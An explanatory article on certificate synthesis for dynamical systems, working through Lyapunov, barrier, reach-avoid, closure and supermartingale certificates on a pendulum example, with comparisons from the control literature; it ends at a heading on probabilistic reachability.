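# Certificate synthesis for verifying and controlling dynamical models, and its limits with learned components

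## What is a certificate, and why prove a property this way?

Control engineers often need to know how a system will behave from every possible starting state, for as long as it runs. For example, an autopilot should return to level flight after a gust, and a robot arm should never swing into the space where people stand. A certificate is a function that proves a claim of this kind. It assigns a number to each state of the system and must satisfy a few inequalities. If the inequalities hold at every state they cover, the claim holds for every possible motion of the system, so engineers don't have to compute the motions. Certificate synthesis is the automatic search for such functions, often together with a controller. The best-known certificates are Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles down, and barrier certificates, which prove that it stays out of a forbidden region.

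### A pendulum with a motor

Take a weight on a rigid rod that hangs from a pivot, with a small motor at the pivot. Two numbers describe it at any moment: the angle $x_1$ between the rod and the downward vertical, in radians, and the angular velocity $x_2$. Together they form the *state*. The angle alone would not do, because a pendulum at the bottom of its arc may be at rest or may be passing through at full speed, and what happens next differs. A *dynamical model* is the rule by which the state changes. In units that make the physical constants equal to one, the rule for the pendulum is

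$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -\sin x_1 + u,$$

where the dot means rate of change over time and $u$ is the torque from the motor. A *trajectory* is the path that the state follows from a given start. An *equilibrium* is a state where every rate of change is zero, so that a system placed exactly there stays there. With the motor off, the pendulum has one equilibrium hanging straight down and another balanced upright.

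The *controller* is the rule that picks $u$. Suppose it measures the velocity and pushes against it, $u = -x_2$, much as friction would. Putting this into the model gives $\dot x_2 = -\sin x_1 - x_2$, so the state alone now determines what happens next. This combination of system and controller is the *closed loop*. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) likewise fixes a feedback law, forms the closed loop, and then looks for a certificate for that loop. The proof therefore no longer applies if the controller changes.

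### Simulation, reachable states and certificates

Suppose we want to prove that the pendulum never reaches an angle of 2 radians if it starts somewhere in the unit disc $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$. One simulated run that reaches 2 radians disproves the claim, numerical error aside. Runs that stay below 2 radians are much weaker evidence, because they cover only finitely many of the disc's infinitely many starting states, and each run stops at some point while the claim covers all future time. If unknown disturbances act on the system, even a single starting state has infinitely many trajectories. Prajna (2005) wrote in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* that verification by simulation is "never exact", since nobody can test all the behaviours and the runs that are tried may miss the bad ones.

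Solving the equations would be better, but we can't do this for most nonlinear systems. Tedrake (2024) points out in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, that even the pendulum has, in practice, no closed-form solution for its angle as a function of the starting state.

A more serious alternative is to compute the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get to from the starting set, and check whether it includes any unsafe states. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) reported that virtually all methods at the time for hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching) worked this way. Researchers could compute the set exactly for some linear systems. For the rest, they approximated it with polygons or ellipsoids, or solved a partial differential equation numerically. The exact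 set still cannot be computed for most nonlinear systems, as *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) notes.

A certificate avoids the computation because of a simple fact from calculus. Let $V$ be a smooth function of the state and write the closed loop as $\dot x = f(x)$. By the chain rule, the rate at which $V$ changes along a trajectory is

$$\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x),$$

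the *Lie derivative* of $V$. The right-hand side contains the current state and nothing else: no time, no starting point, no solution of the equations. So "$V$ falls along every trajectory, forever" follows from "$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) < 0$ at every state $x$". The first statement is about infinitely many infinitely long paths. The second is an inequality in a few real variables, and algebra or a computer can work on that.

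### The example in full: stability

For small angles $\sin x_1$ is close to $x_1$, which gives the linear model

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 - x_2.$$

The algebra is shortest here, so the sine can wait.

Energy is the natural first guess for a function that should fall. In this model it is $E = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, and its rate of change works out as $\dot E = -x_2^2$. Energy never rises, then, but at the end of each swing, where the velocity is zero, it momentarily does not fall either. The inequality by itself does not show that the pendulum comes to rest. Tedrake meets the same snag with the energy of the full pendulum and closes the gap with an extra argument (LaSalle's principle): the system cannot linger at zero velocity except at an equilibrium. Another way out is to pick a better function. Add a cross term and drop the factor of one half:

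$$V = x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2 = \left(x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2\right)^2 + \tfrac34 x_2^2.$$

Written as a sum of squares, $V$ is plainly positive everywhere except at the origin, where it is zero. Its Lie derivative is

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot V &= (2x_1 + x_2)\,x_2 + (x_1 + 2x_2)(-x_1 - x_2)\\
&= 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2 - x_1^2 - 3x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2\\
&= -x_1^2 - x_1x_2 - x_2^2 = -V.
\end{aligned}$$

So $V$ shrinks at a rate equal to its own value, which gives $V(t) = V(0)\,e^{-t}$ along any trajectory. $V$ is a *Lyapunov function*, meaning that it is positive away from the equilibrium and decreases along every trajectory.

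To turn this into a statement about the pendulum, compare $V$ with the squared distance from the origin, $r^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The difference $V - \tfrac12 r^2$ equals $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$, and $\tfrac32 r^2 - V$ equals $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. Neither can be negative, so $\tfrac12 r^2 \le V \le \tfrac32 r^2$. It follows that

$$r(t) \le \sqrt3\; r(0)\, e^{-t/2}.$$

Wherever it starts, the state stays within about 1.73 times its initial distance from rest, and that distance decays exponentially at an explicit rate, which is a strong form of stability. For linear systems, solving a matrix equation gives such functions directly, including the cross term. For other systems, someone has to search for them ("How is a certificate found?").

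### The same function as a barrier

Now return to the question about 2 radians. The starting set is the unit disc, the unsafe set is every state with $x_1 \ge 2$, and the candidate is $B = V - 2$. A *barrier certificate* has to meet three conditions:

- On the starting set, $B \le 0$. On the disc $V \le \tfrac32 r^2 \le 1.5$, so $B$ is at most $-0.5$.
- On the unsafe set, $B > 0$. Regrouping the squares gives $V = (x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1)^2 + \tfrac34 x_1^2$, which is at least 3 when $x_1 \ge 2$, so $B$ is at least 1.
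- Wherever $B = 0$, the Lie derivative of $B$ is negative. There $V = 2$, so $\dot B = \dot V = -2$.

These conditions guarantee that no trajectory starting in the disc reaches the unsafe set, however long it runs. If one did, $B$ would start below zero and end above zero along it, so there would be a first moment when $B$ equalled zero. $B$ could not be decreasing at that moment, because it had been negative until then. But the third condition requires $B$ to be decreasing at every state where it is zero, so no such trajectory can exist.

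The states with $V \le 2$ fill a tilted ellipse, and the argument shows that no trajectory leaves it. A set with this property is an *invariant set*. Since the ellipse contains the disc, it also contains everything reachable from the disc. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) states the general version as a corollary, that the set $B \le 0$ is always an over-approximation of the reachable set. Certificates and reachability computation are therefore more similar than they look, and differ in how good the approximation must be. The ellipse here is larger than it needs to be ($V \le 1.5$ would also have worked), but this doesn't matter because its largest angle is $\sqrt{8/3}$, about 1.63 radians, which is less than 2. Prajna makes the same point against methods that look for the smallest invariant set around the starting states. That set can be very hard to find,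 and any invariant set that separates the two regions is enough.

All of this concerns the linear model, and at an angle of 1 radian the linear model is not very accurate. So put the sine back. The first two conditions never mentioned the model and stand as they are. The Lie derivative becomes

$$\dot V = -\left(x_2^2 + (2\sin x_1 - x_1)\,x_2 + x_1 \sin x_1\right).$$

For $x_1 = 0$ this is $-x_2^2$. For any other angle, the bracket is a quadratic in $x_2$. It has no real root, and is therefore positive, as long as the ratio $\sin x_1 / x_1$ lies between about 0.134 and 1.866. Inside the ellipse the angle stays within 1.63 radians, where the ratio is between 0.61 and 1. So $V$ decreases throughout the ellipse except at rest, and $B$ is also a valid barrier for the true pendulum equation, which has no closed-form solution.

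Stability carries over less completely. Under the true equation, the pendulum still converges to the hanging position from every state in the ellipse. It does not converge from every possible state, because the upright position is also an equilibrium, so a pendulum that starts there stays there. The ellipse lies inside the *region of attraction* of the hanging position, the set of states from which the system converges to it.

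### What the proof depends on

Every certificate depends on the model, on the stated sets and on the check of the inequalities.

As the pendulum example showed, a certificate's proof depends on the model. The proof for the linear model did not cover the sine equation, so the third condition had to be checked again. Worn bearings or a saturating motor would also require rechecking it. The inequalities above hold with a *margin* (0.5 on the disc, 1 on the unsafe set, 2 on the boundary), and a margin in the Lie derivative can absorb some modelling error. The section "What does a certificate prove when the model or the sensing was learned from data?" discusses how much it can absorb when the model came from data.

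The guarantee also covers only the stated sets. For example, the barrier guarantees nothing about a pendulum that starts at $x_1 = 1.5$, $x_2 = 1$, where $V = 4.75$. Any barrier for this model would also fail to rule out a burnt-out motor, because the state includes only angle and velocity, not temperature.

The inequalities must hold at infinitely many states, so checking them at sample points is not a proof unless something else bounds their values between those points. The exact form of the inequalities matters too. In their 2004 paper, Prajna and Jadbabaie required only that $\dot B \le 0$ where $B = 0$, which is too weak. A counterexample is a point that moves along a line with $\dot x = 1$, with starting set $x \le -1$, unsafe set $x \ge 1$ and $B = x^3$. The function $B$ is negative on the starting set and positive on the unsafe set. It is zero only at $x = 0$, where $\dot B = 3x^2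 = 0$. All the conditions of the 2004 theorem hold, yet the point moves into the unsafe set. Prajna's thesis a year later uses the strict inequality $\dot B < 0$, as do Edwards and colleagues. The thesis also gives an alternative condition, $\dot B \le 0$ at every state, which $x^3$ fails.

A method for producing certificates is *sound* if it never accepts a false certificate, and *complete* if it finds a certificate whenever the property holds. A safety argument requires soundness but not completeness. If a sound but incomplete method finds no certificate, the system may be unsafe, or the method may have searched among the wrong functions.

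A candidate certificate can be guessed without rigour, as long as the check that follows is rigorous. Ratschan (2017), in *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, builds candidate barriers from simulated trajectories, partly by heuristics. A separate check then proves them, for systems that allow one. Edwards and colleagues similarly use a neural network to supply the candidate and an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers, to look for a state that violates the conditions. Their procedure is sound, but it may not terminate even when the candidate is valid.

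### A short history

Aleksandr Lyapunov published the stability method in his doctoral dissertation of 1892. He saw that any function satisfying the right inequalities could serve as the falling function, not only the physical energy. The work drew little attention until the Cold War, when engineers found that it could handle the nonlinear guidance systems of aircraft and missiles. They still had to find the function by hand, using physical intuition. Around 2000 Pablo Parrilo and others turned the search for a polynomial Lyapunov function for polynomial systems into a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve efficiently. Prajna and Jadbabaie extended the approach from stability to safety in 2004. They took the term "barrier certificate" from earlier work on testing models against data. The underlying idea of an invariant set is older, and Mitio Nagumo proved a basic theorem about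 such sets in 1942. In the late 2010s researchers began to use neural networks as the candidate functions and solvers to check them. More recently, *BarrierBench* (2025) tested how well large language models find such functions, and *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) describes barrier certificates as one of the standard approaches to safety.

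## Which properties can a certificate prove?

The pendulum had to settle and stay below a given angle. Many tasks require more. A docking spacecraft, for example, has to reach the port, keep clear of the station on the way and stay at the port afterwards. In a framework published in *Annual Reviews in Control* in 2025, Edwards and colleagues sort such requirements by three labels. *Arrive* means the system reaches a target, either in finite time or in the limit. *Avoid* means it stays out of an unsafe region. *Remain* means it stays in some region permanently after arriving.

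The seven properties use six sets. $X$ is the domain on which the inequalities must hold, and $X_I$ is the set of starting states. $X_U$ is the unsafe set, and the safe set $X_S$ is everything outside it. $X_G$ is the goal set, and $X_F$ is the final set, a region around the goal where the system should stay. The equilibrium is $x^*$. In the table, $\partial S$ is the boundary of a set $S$, $\operatorname{int} S$ is its interior, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant.

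| Certificate | Labels | What it proves | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | arrive, remain | Trajectories from some set around $x^*$ converge to $x^*$ | $V(x^*)=0$; $V>0$ and $\dot V<0$ at every other state in $X$ |
| Region-of-attraction certificate | arrive, remain | Trajectories from the named set $X_I$ converge to $x^*$ | The Lyapunov conditions hold on all of $\{V\le\beta\}$, which contains $X_I$ and lies inside $X$ |
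| Barrier certificate | avoid | No trajectory from $X_I$ ever enters $X_U$ | $B\le 0$ on $X_I$; $B>0$ on $X_U$; $\dot B<0$ where $B=0$ |
| Stable-while-avoid | arrive, avoid, remain | Trajectories from $X_I$ converge to $x^*$ and never enter $X_U$ | A region-of-attraction certificate $V$ and a barrier certificate $B$ for the same $X_I$ |
| Reach-while-avoid | arrive, avoid | Trajectories from $X_I$ reach $X_G$ in finite time and stay in $X_S$ until then | $V\le 0$ on $X_I$; $V>0$ on $\partial X_S$; $\dot V\le-\gamma$ where $V\le 0$ in $X_S$, outside $X_G$ |
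| Reach-and-stay-while-avoid | arrive, avoid, remain | As above, and from some moment on they never leave $X_F$ | $V\le 0$ on $X_I$; $V>0$ on $\partial X_S$; $\dot V\le-\gamma$ where $V\le 0$ in $X_S$, outside $X_F$; for some $\beta<0$, $V>\beta$ on $\partial X_F$ and $\dot V\le-\gamma$ on $X_F\setminus\operatorname{int}\{V\le\beta\}$ |
| Reach-avoid-remain | arrive, avoid, remain | Trajectories from $X_I$ safely reach the named goal $X_G$ and never leave $X_F$ afterwards | A reach-while-avoid certificate $V$ for $X_G$; $B\le 0$ on $X_G$; $B>0$ on $\partial X_F$; $\dot B<0$ where $B=0$ |

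The first two rows have the same two labels, and three other certificates have all three. Certificates with the same labels differ in whether the system arrives in finite time or only in the limit, and in which sets the engineer can fix in advance.

### Convergence from a starting set named in advance

If $V$ is a Lyapunov function, no trajectory can leave a set $\{V\le c\}$ that lies wholly inside $X$, as in the pendulum example. $V$ also cannot level off above zero, because its rate of decrease has a positive minimum away from the equilibrium, so the trajectory converges. Edwards and colleagues define stability as this convergence alone, which lets them state all seven properties in terms of sets. The textbook definition also requires that small disturbances stay small. A Lyapunov function proves this too, because trajectories that start in a small set $\{V\le c\}$ cannot leave it.

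The argument does not cover states whose level set extends outside $X$. For the true pendulum equation, with the sine, the function $V=x_1^2+x_1x_2+x_2^2$ meets every Lyapunov condition on the box $|x_1|\le 2.7$, $|x_2|\le 5$. But a pendulum that starts in this box at $x_1=2.5$ with velocity 4 leaves the box and goes over the top with a velocity of about 3.3. Friction only removes energy, so it can never climb back over the top to the equilibrium at $x_1=0$. So the region of attraction does not contain the whole box, even though the Lyapunov function is valid there.

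The region-of-attraction certificate closes this gap with a number $\beta$ that defines the region $V\le\beta$. For $\beta=5$, this region is an ellipse that reaches an angle of 2.58 radians, so it fits inside the box, and every state in it converges. That includes $x_1=1.5$, $x_2=1$, the state for which the barrier $V-2$ gave no guarantee. An engineer who needs convergence from a particular starting set can look for a function whose level set encloses it. The starting set can be in separate pieces, as in a test problem from Edwards and colleagues that starts from two discs on opposite sides of the equilibrium.

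### Reaching a goal, and what happens afterwards

In a reach-while-avoid certificate, $V$ starts at or below zero and decreases at a rate of at least $\gamma$ while the system is outside the goal. $V$ therefore stays at or below zero, so the trajectory cannot touch the boundary of the safe set, where $V$ is positive. A condition on the boundary is enough because a continuous trajectory cannot leave the set without crossing it. Since $V$ is continuous and the safe set is closed and bounded, $V$ has a minimum $m$ there and cannot fall below it, so the system must reach the goal within time $(V(x_0)-m)/\gamma$.

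This deadline can be very loose. Suppose the linear pendulum model starts in the unit disc, the safe set is the disc of radius 2.1, and the goal is the disc of radius 0.1. The function $V-2$ satisfies the conditions with $\gamma=0.005$, which gives a deadline of 299 time units. The model actually reaches the goal within 5.7 time units, because $V$ decays exponentially. The function $\ln(V/2)$ also satisfies the conditions once it is smoothed near the origin, where the rate condition does not apply. It falls at a rate of exactly 1, which gives the deadline of 5.7. Both functions prove the same property, but only the second gives a deadline tight enough to help with planning around the arrival time.

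The certificate places no condition on $\dot V$ inside the goal, so it does not prove that the system stays there. For example, suppose a point moves along a line with $\dot x=1$, starting in $[-1,0]$, where the safe set is $[-2,3]$ and the goal is $[1,2]$. Let $V=-1.5-x$ up to $x=1$, and let $V$ then bend upwards inside the goal so that it is positive from $x=2$ onwards. This $V$ meets all the conditions, but the point passes through the goal and leaves the safe set at $x=3$. A reach-while-avoid certificate therefore suits tasks that end on arrival, such as a handover to another controller, but would be a poor choice for the docking spacecraft.

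The reach-and-stay version adds a lower level, $\beta$. By the same reasoning, the trajectory enters $X_F$. Inside $X_F$, $V$ keeps falling until it drops to $\beta$, though the system may leave and re-enter $X_F$ before then. After that, the trajectory stays in the part of $X_F$ where $V\le\beta$, because this part does not touch the boundary of $X_F$, where $V$ is above $\beta$, and $V$ decreases all along its edge. This trapping region acts as the goal, but its size and shape are determined by the search and not chosen in advance.

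Reach-avoid-remain lets the engineer choose both the goal and the final set, $X_F$. Its second function, $B$, is a barrier certificate with the goal as its starting set and the boundary of $X_F$ as its unsafe set. It proves that a trajectory that reaches the goal stays inside $X_F$ from then on, whatever its state on arrival. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) poses such a task for an inverted pendulum with two control inputs. Angle and velocity start anywhere between $-2$ and $2$ and must never leave the range from $-3$ to $3$. They must come within 0.1 of the upright position and then stay within 0.2 of it. The paper's software finds a controller and both functions together.

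### Why two functions instead of one

A single function that meets both sets of conditions could also prove a stable-while-avoid property, and other researchers have built these "Lyapunov-barrier" functions. Edwards and colleagues use a pair because they find two functions easier to synthesise and reuse. Using a pair is just as sound, because each function proves its claim for every trajectory from $X_I$, so both claims hold for all of them.

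The pendulum shows why it can be difficult to prove convergence and safety with one function. If the unsafe region in the linear model is moved from $x_1\ge 2$ to $x_1\ge 1.2$, $V$ still proves convergence with a decay rate of 1 ($\dot V=-V$). But it can no longer serve as the barrier, because the smallest ellipse $V\le c$ that contains the unit disc reaches an angle of 1.41, which is inside the unsafe region. The function $W=x_1^2+0.2\,x_1x_2+x_2^2$ has rounder level sets that fit the disc more closely, and $W-1.2$ is a valid barrier. $W$ is also a Lyapunov function, so it could prove both properties, but it proves a decay rate of only about 0.2. Using $V$ for convergence and $W$ for safety keeps the rate of 1. In a harder problem, the family of functions that the search covers might not contain any single function that proves both properties.

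The authors do not follow this policy everywhere. Reach-and-stay-while-avoid uses one function for all its conditions, with the extra constant $\beta$ tying them together.

### Models that move in steps

Many models change in steps, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$, for instance because a digital controller acts at fixed intervals. There is no rate of change to compute, so the one-step difference

$$\Delta V(x) = V(f(x)) - V(x)$$

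takes the place of the Lie derivative. The other conditions on a Lyapunov function stay the same.

A certificate for the continuous model need not survive the change. Replace the linear pendulum by steps of length $h$, so that $x_1$ becomes $x_1+hx_2$ and $x_2$ becomes $x_2-h(x_1+x_2)$. For the same $V$ as before, the algebra gives

$$\Delta V = -h(1-h)\,V.$$

For steps shorter than 1, $V$ is still a Lyapunov function. At $h=1$, $V$ stops falling, and the stepped model cycles forever through the six states $(1,0)$, $(1,-1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. For longer steps, $V$ grows.

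Barrier certificates need a more careful change, because a step can jump over the level $B=0$ without landing on it. Suppose $f(x)=-1-2x$ and $B=x$, with $-1$ as the only starting state and $x\ge 1$ as the unsafe set. At $x=0$, the only state where $B=0$, the next state is $-1$ and $B$ falls. But the starting state goes directly to 1. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Closure Certificates*, therefore impose the third condition on the whole region below the barrier:

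$$B(x)\le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(x))\le 0 \quad\text{at every state } x.$$

Induction over the steps then proves safety. Requiring $\Delta B\le 0$ at every state is stricter and also works.

The reach-while-avoid argument carries over to discrete time with similar changes. $V$ must be positive on the whole unsafe set, not only on its boundary, and $\Delta V\le-\gamma$ replaces the rate condition. The number of steps to the goal is then bounded. Edwards and colleagues leave discrete-time certificates out of their framework, although they note that the properties also make sense for discrete-time models. Their software supports discrete time only for Lyapunov and barrier functions.

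### Longer specifications

Engineers often write requirements in linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Edwards and colleagues translate several of their properties into it. "Always $S$" is safety, so a barrier certificate proves it. "$S$ until $T$" requires the system to reach $T$ and stay in $S$ until then, which is reach-while-avoid. "Eventually $T$" is reach-while-avoid with no unsafe set. "$S$ weak until $T$" also allows the system to stay in $S$ forever without reaching $T$. Edwards and colleagues propose to prove a weak until with either a reach-while-avoid certificate or a barrier certificate. This method is sound, but it can fail to prove a property that holds. If some trajectories from $X_I$ reach $T$ while others stay in $S$ forever without reaching $T$, the property holds, but no reach-while-avoid certificate exists for $X_I$.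 There may be no barrier certificate either, because the trajectories that reach $T$ can leave $S$ afterwards.

A small change to the barrier conditions handles this case. *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Lamperski, 2014) requires $\dot B\le 0$ only inside a chosen region $Y$. A certificate that meets the changed conditions proves that no trajectory from $Y_0$ can reach $Y_1$ without first leaving $Y$. If $Y$ is everything outside $T$ and $Y_1$ is everything outside both $S$ and $T$, this property is a weak until.

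They use these relative barriers to build a method for arbitrary formulas (without the "next" operator, which has no natural meaning in continuous time). Standard software turns the negation of the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite graph that reads the sequence of regions a trajectory visits. The trajectory violates the specification exactly when some run of the automaton on that sequence passes through an accepting node infinitely often. Every such run contains a path from an initial node to an accepting node, followed by a cycle back to it. The method cuts these paths and cycles into pieces of three consecutive nodes. Each piece describes a motion, "start in $Y_0$, stay in $Y$, reach $Y_1$", that a relative barrier can show to be impossible. For each accepting node, it is enough to block every path to it or every cycle through it.

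In one worked example, a system with two state variables must satisfy two rules. After visiting region C, it may never enter region D, and if it starts in region A, it may enter C only after passing through region B. The automaton has five nodes and three paths to its accepting node. Two barriers block all three paths. The first shows that trajectories from A cannot reach C while they stay outside B, and the second shows that no trajectory from C reaches D. The first barrier is a polynomial of degree 10.

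The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of edges in the graph. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also state that the method is incomplete, because a violation may be impossible even when each of its three-node pieces is possible on its own.

Murali and colleagues identify a deeper weakness. Blocking a path shows that the automaton never reaches its accepting node, but the specification only forbids infinitely many visits. Suppose a machine may overheat a few times while it warms up and must then stay cool. If it overheats during warm-up, it can still meet the requirement, but no barrier against overheating exists. The proof has to show that the machine overheats only finitely many times.

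A closure certificate is a function $\mathcal T(x,y)$ on pairs of states, with conditions that ensure $\mathcal T(x,y)\ge 0$ whenever the system can get from $x$ to $y$. The first condition, $\mathcal T(x,f(x))\ge 0$, covers one step. The second, that $\mathcal T(f(x),y)\ge 0$ implies $\mathcal T(x,y)\ge 0$, extends the claim to any number of steps. A proof of safety also requires $\mathcal T$ to be below some fixed negative number for every pair of a starting state and an unsafe state. A proof that the system visits a region only finitely many times instead requires a quantity that has a lower limit and drops by at least a fixed amount between one visit and any later one.

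Closure certificates can be simpler than barriers even for plain safety. In one small example, the starting states are 1, 3 and 5, the unsafe states are 2 and 4, and the system moves from every starting state to 0 and stays there. No polynomial barrier of degree two exists, because it would have to change sign more often than a quadratic can. The linear function $\mathcal T(x,y)=-y$ is a valid closure certificate. However, a closure certificate takes two states as input, so the search runs over twice as many variables.

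*Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) adapts barrier certificates to prove that a system visits a region only finitely often, and shows that existing search techniques can be extended to find them. *A hybrid barrier certificate approach to satisfy linear temporal logic specifications* (2020) extends certificates for "eventually" properties to systems that mix continuous motion with jumps.

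### How general is the framework?

The framework can be called "general" mainly because all seven certificates consist of inequalities on a function or its Lie derivative over given sets, so one search procedure can serve them all. Users of the software can add a new certificate by supplying a training objective and the negation of its conditions. None of the earlier tools that Edwards and colleagues compare covered region-of-attraction, stable-while-avoid or reach-avoid-remain properties. Much of the mathematics is older. The reach-while-avoid and reach-and-stay conditions come from Verdier, and reach-avoid-remain is the certificate that Edwards and colleagues present as original.

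The framework is less general in the properties it can specify. The paper concludes that it can provide certificates for properties that a deterministic finite automaton can express, meaning a finite graph that reads a sequence of regions and accepts or rejects it. Taken literally, this includes "visit A, then B", which needs only three nodes, but the paper also lists sequences of targets among the things it has not considered. Chaining reach-while-avoid certificates would cover many such cases, with one certificate leading from the starting set to A and another using A as its starting set and leading to B. However, the second certificate has to work from every state in A, including states that no trajectory from the original starting set ever enters. The paper also leaves general liveness, such as a requirement to return to a region infinitely often, for future work.

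Oscillation is harder to accommodate. A pendulum clock should settle into a steady swing, which is a closed loop in the state space that nearby trajectories approach, called a *limit cycle*. LaSalle's principle can prove this kind of convergence with a function that never rises and whose rate of change is zero on the cycle. But the function has to be tailored to the cycle, so the engineer must know where the cycle is before setting up the search. Edwards and colleagues found automatic synthesis impractical without that knowledge. A weaker claim is often enough. If the swing only has to settle within some tolerance, the engineer can use a ring of states that should contain the cycle as the final set and look for a reach-and-stay-while-avoid certificate, which does not require the cycle's exact location.

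All seven certificates also assume a deterministic model. For a system with random disturbances, the claim that no trajectory ever enters the unsafe set is often false or unprovable, so the certificate has to bound the probability of entering it instead.

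## What can be proved when the system is random?

Suppose the state of a system is a single positive number that starts at 1. At each step, the system multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.25, with equal probability and independently of earlier steps. The system is unsafe once the state reaches 10. The state tends to shrink, since one rise and one fall together multiply it by 0.625. But eleven rises in a row take it from 1 to 11.6, and the probability of that is 1 in 2,048. So no barrier certificate can prove this system safe. But the system rarely becomes unsafe, and a certificate can bound the probability that it does.

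*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) uses ordinary barrier certificates for the worst case. When the system is random, a certificate instead gives an upper bound on the probability that a trajectory reaches the unsafe set.

### A function that does not rise on average

Write the model as $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,w_t)$, where $w_t$ is a disturbance that comes afresh at each step from a fixed probability distribution. A *supermartingale certificate* is a function $V$ with three properties:

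- $V(x)\ge 0$ at every state.
- $V(x)\ge 1$ at every unsafe state.
- $\mathbb E[V(f(x,w))]\le V(x)$ at every safe state, where $\mathbb E$ is the average over the disturbance.

The probability that a system starting at $x_0$ ever becomes unsafe is then at most $V(x_0)$. The term "supermartingale" comes from probability theory, where it means a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current one.

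For the proof, we freeze the state when it first becomes unsafe. The average of $V$ still never rises, so after $n$ steps it is at most $V(x_0)$. Let $P_n$ be the probability that the system has become unsafe by then. On those trajectories $V$ is at least 1, and on all others it is at least 0, so the average of $V$ is at least $P_n$. Hence $P_n\le V(x_0)$ for every $n$, and as $n$ grows, $P_n$ approaches the probability of ever becoming unsafe. This bound is Ville's inequality. For example, a gambler who starts with 10 pence, plays games that never favour the player, and cannot go into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever holding a pound. The ban on debt corresponds to $V\ge 0$. Without it the bound fails, because a gambler with unlimited credit can keep doubling the stake until a win comes.

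One certificate for the multiplying system is $V=x/10$, which equals 1 at the edge of the unsafe set. The average multiplier is $(0.5+1.25)/2=0.875$, so $V$ falls on average, and the probability of ever reaching 10 is at most its starting value, 10%. Another certificate for the same system, $V=x^2/100$, gives a tighter bound of 1%. It also falls on average, because the average multiplier of $x^2$ is $(0.25+1.5625)/2\approx 0.906$.

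The cube does not work, because its average multiplier is 1.039, which is above 1. The highest power that works is about 2.76, and it gives a bound of 0.17%. At this power the average of $V$ stays constant, so we can also check how tight the bound is. Trajectories that never become unsafe shrink towards zero and eventually contribute nothing to the average, while the others first cross the limit at a value between 10 and 12.5. The true probability therefore lies between $12.5^{-2.76}$ and $10^{-2.76}$, or roughly between 0.09% and 0.17%. The first certificate overstated the danger by a factor of more than fifty. A weak bound may reflect a dangerous system or a poorly chosen function, and we cannot tell which from the bound alone.

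Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proves that the three conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, meaning that if the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most $\delta$, some certificate has $V(x_0)\le\delta$. One such certificate is the function that gives the exact probability of becoming unsafe from each state. It is 1 at unsafe states and never negative, and at a safe state it equals the average of its values at the possible next states. But engineers don't usually know this function, and it may be hard to represent. For the multiplying system, it jumps from below 0.6 to 1 as the state reaches 10, which polynomials and the usual neural networks can't match exactly because they are continuous.

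### Noise that never dies down

In the multiplying system the random changes shrink along with the state. Many physical disturbances don't. Take the stepped pendulum from the last section with steps of length 0.1, and at each step add a random kick to the velocity, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03. For $V=x_1^2+x_1x_2+x_2^2$, the average next value is

$$0.91\,V+0.0009.$$

Near rest, $V$ now rises on average. If the kicks are normally distributed, no other function can give a useful bound over unlimited time either. Every long stretch of steps has some small chance of pushing the pendulum past 2 radians, so this eventually happens with probability 1.

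Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, make the same observation about unbounded noise and consider only a fixed number of steps, $H$. They let $V$ rise by up to $\beta$ per step on average and require $V\le\gamma$ on the starting set. The probability of becoming unsafe within $H$ steps is then at most $\gamma+\beta H$, by a 2012 result of Steinhardt and Tedrake. For the pendulum, we can use $V/3$, which is at least 1 wherever the angle is 2 or more and rises by at most 0.0003 per step on average. If the pendulum starts at rest, $\gamma=0$, so the chance of reaching 2 radians within 100 steps is at most 3%. If it may start anywhere in the unit disc, $\gamma=0.5$ and the bound is 53%, which is of little use.

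Mathiesen and colleagues represent $V$ by a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and train it to make $\gamma+\beta H$ small. They compared it with polynomials found by convex optimisation on three systems. The hardest was the Dubins car, a simple non-polynomial model of a steered vehicle. These are the probabilities of staying safe that each certificate guarantees:

| Certificate | Linear system (2 variables) | Polynomial system (2 variables) | Dubins car (3 variables) |
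|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 69.1% | 0% | none found |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | 97.5% | 23.3% | none found |
| Polynomial, degree 13 | 99.84% | 68.1% | none found |
| Polynomial, degree 15 | 99.976% | none found | none found |
| Neural network | 99.997% | 99.2% | 87.0% |

The middle column illustrates the same point as the multiplying system. The guarantee ranges from nothing to 99.2%, although the system is the same in every row. The network's advantage depends on the problem. On the linear system, the best polynomial nearly matched the network's guarantee and took minutes, while training and checking the network took a few hours.

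### Reaching a goal with high probability

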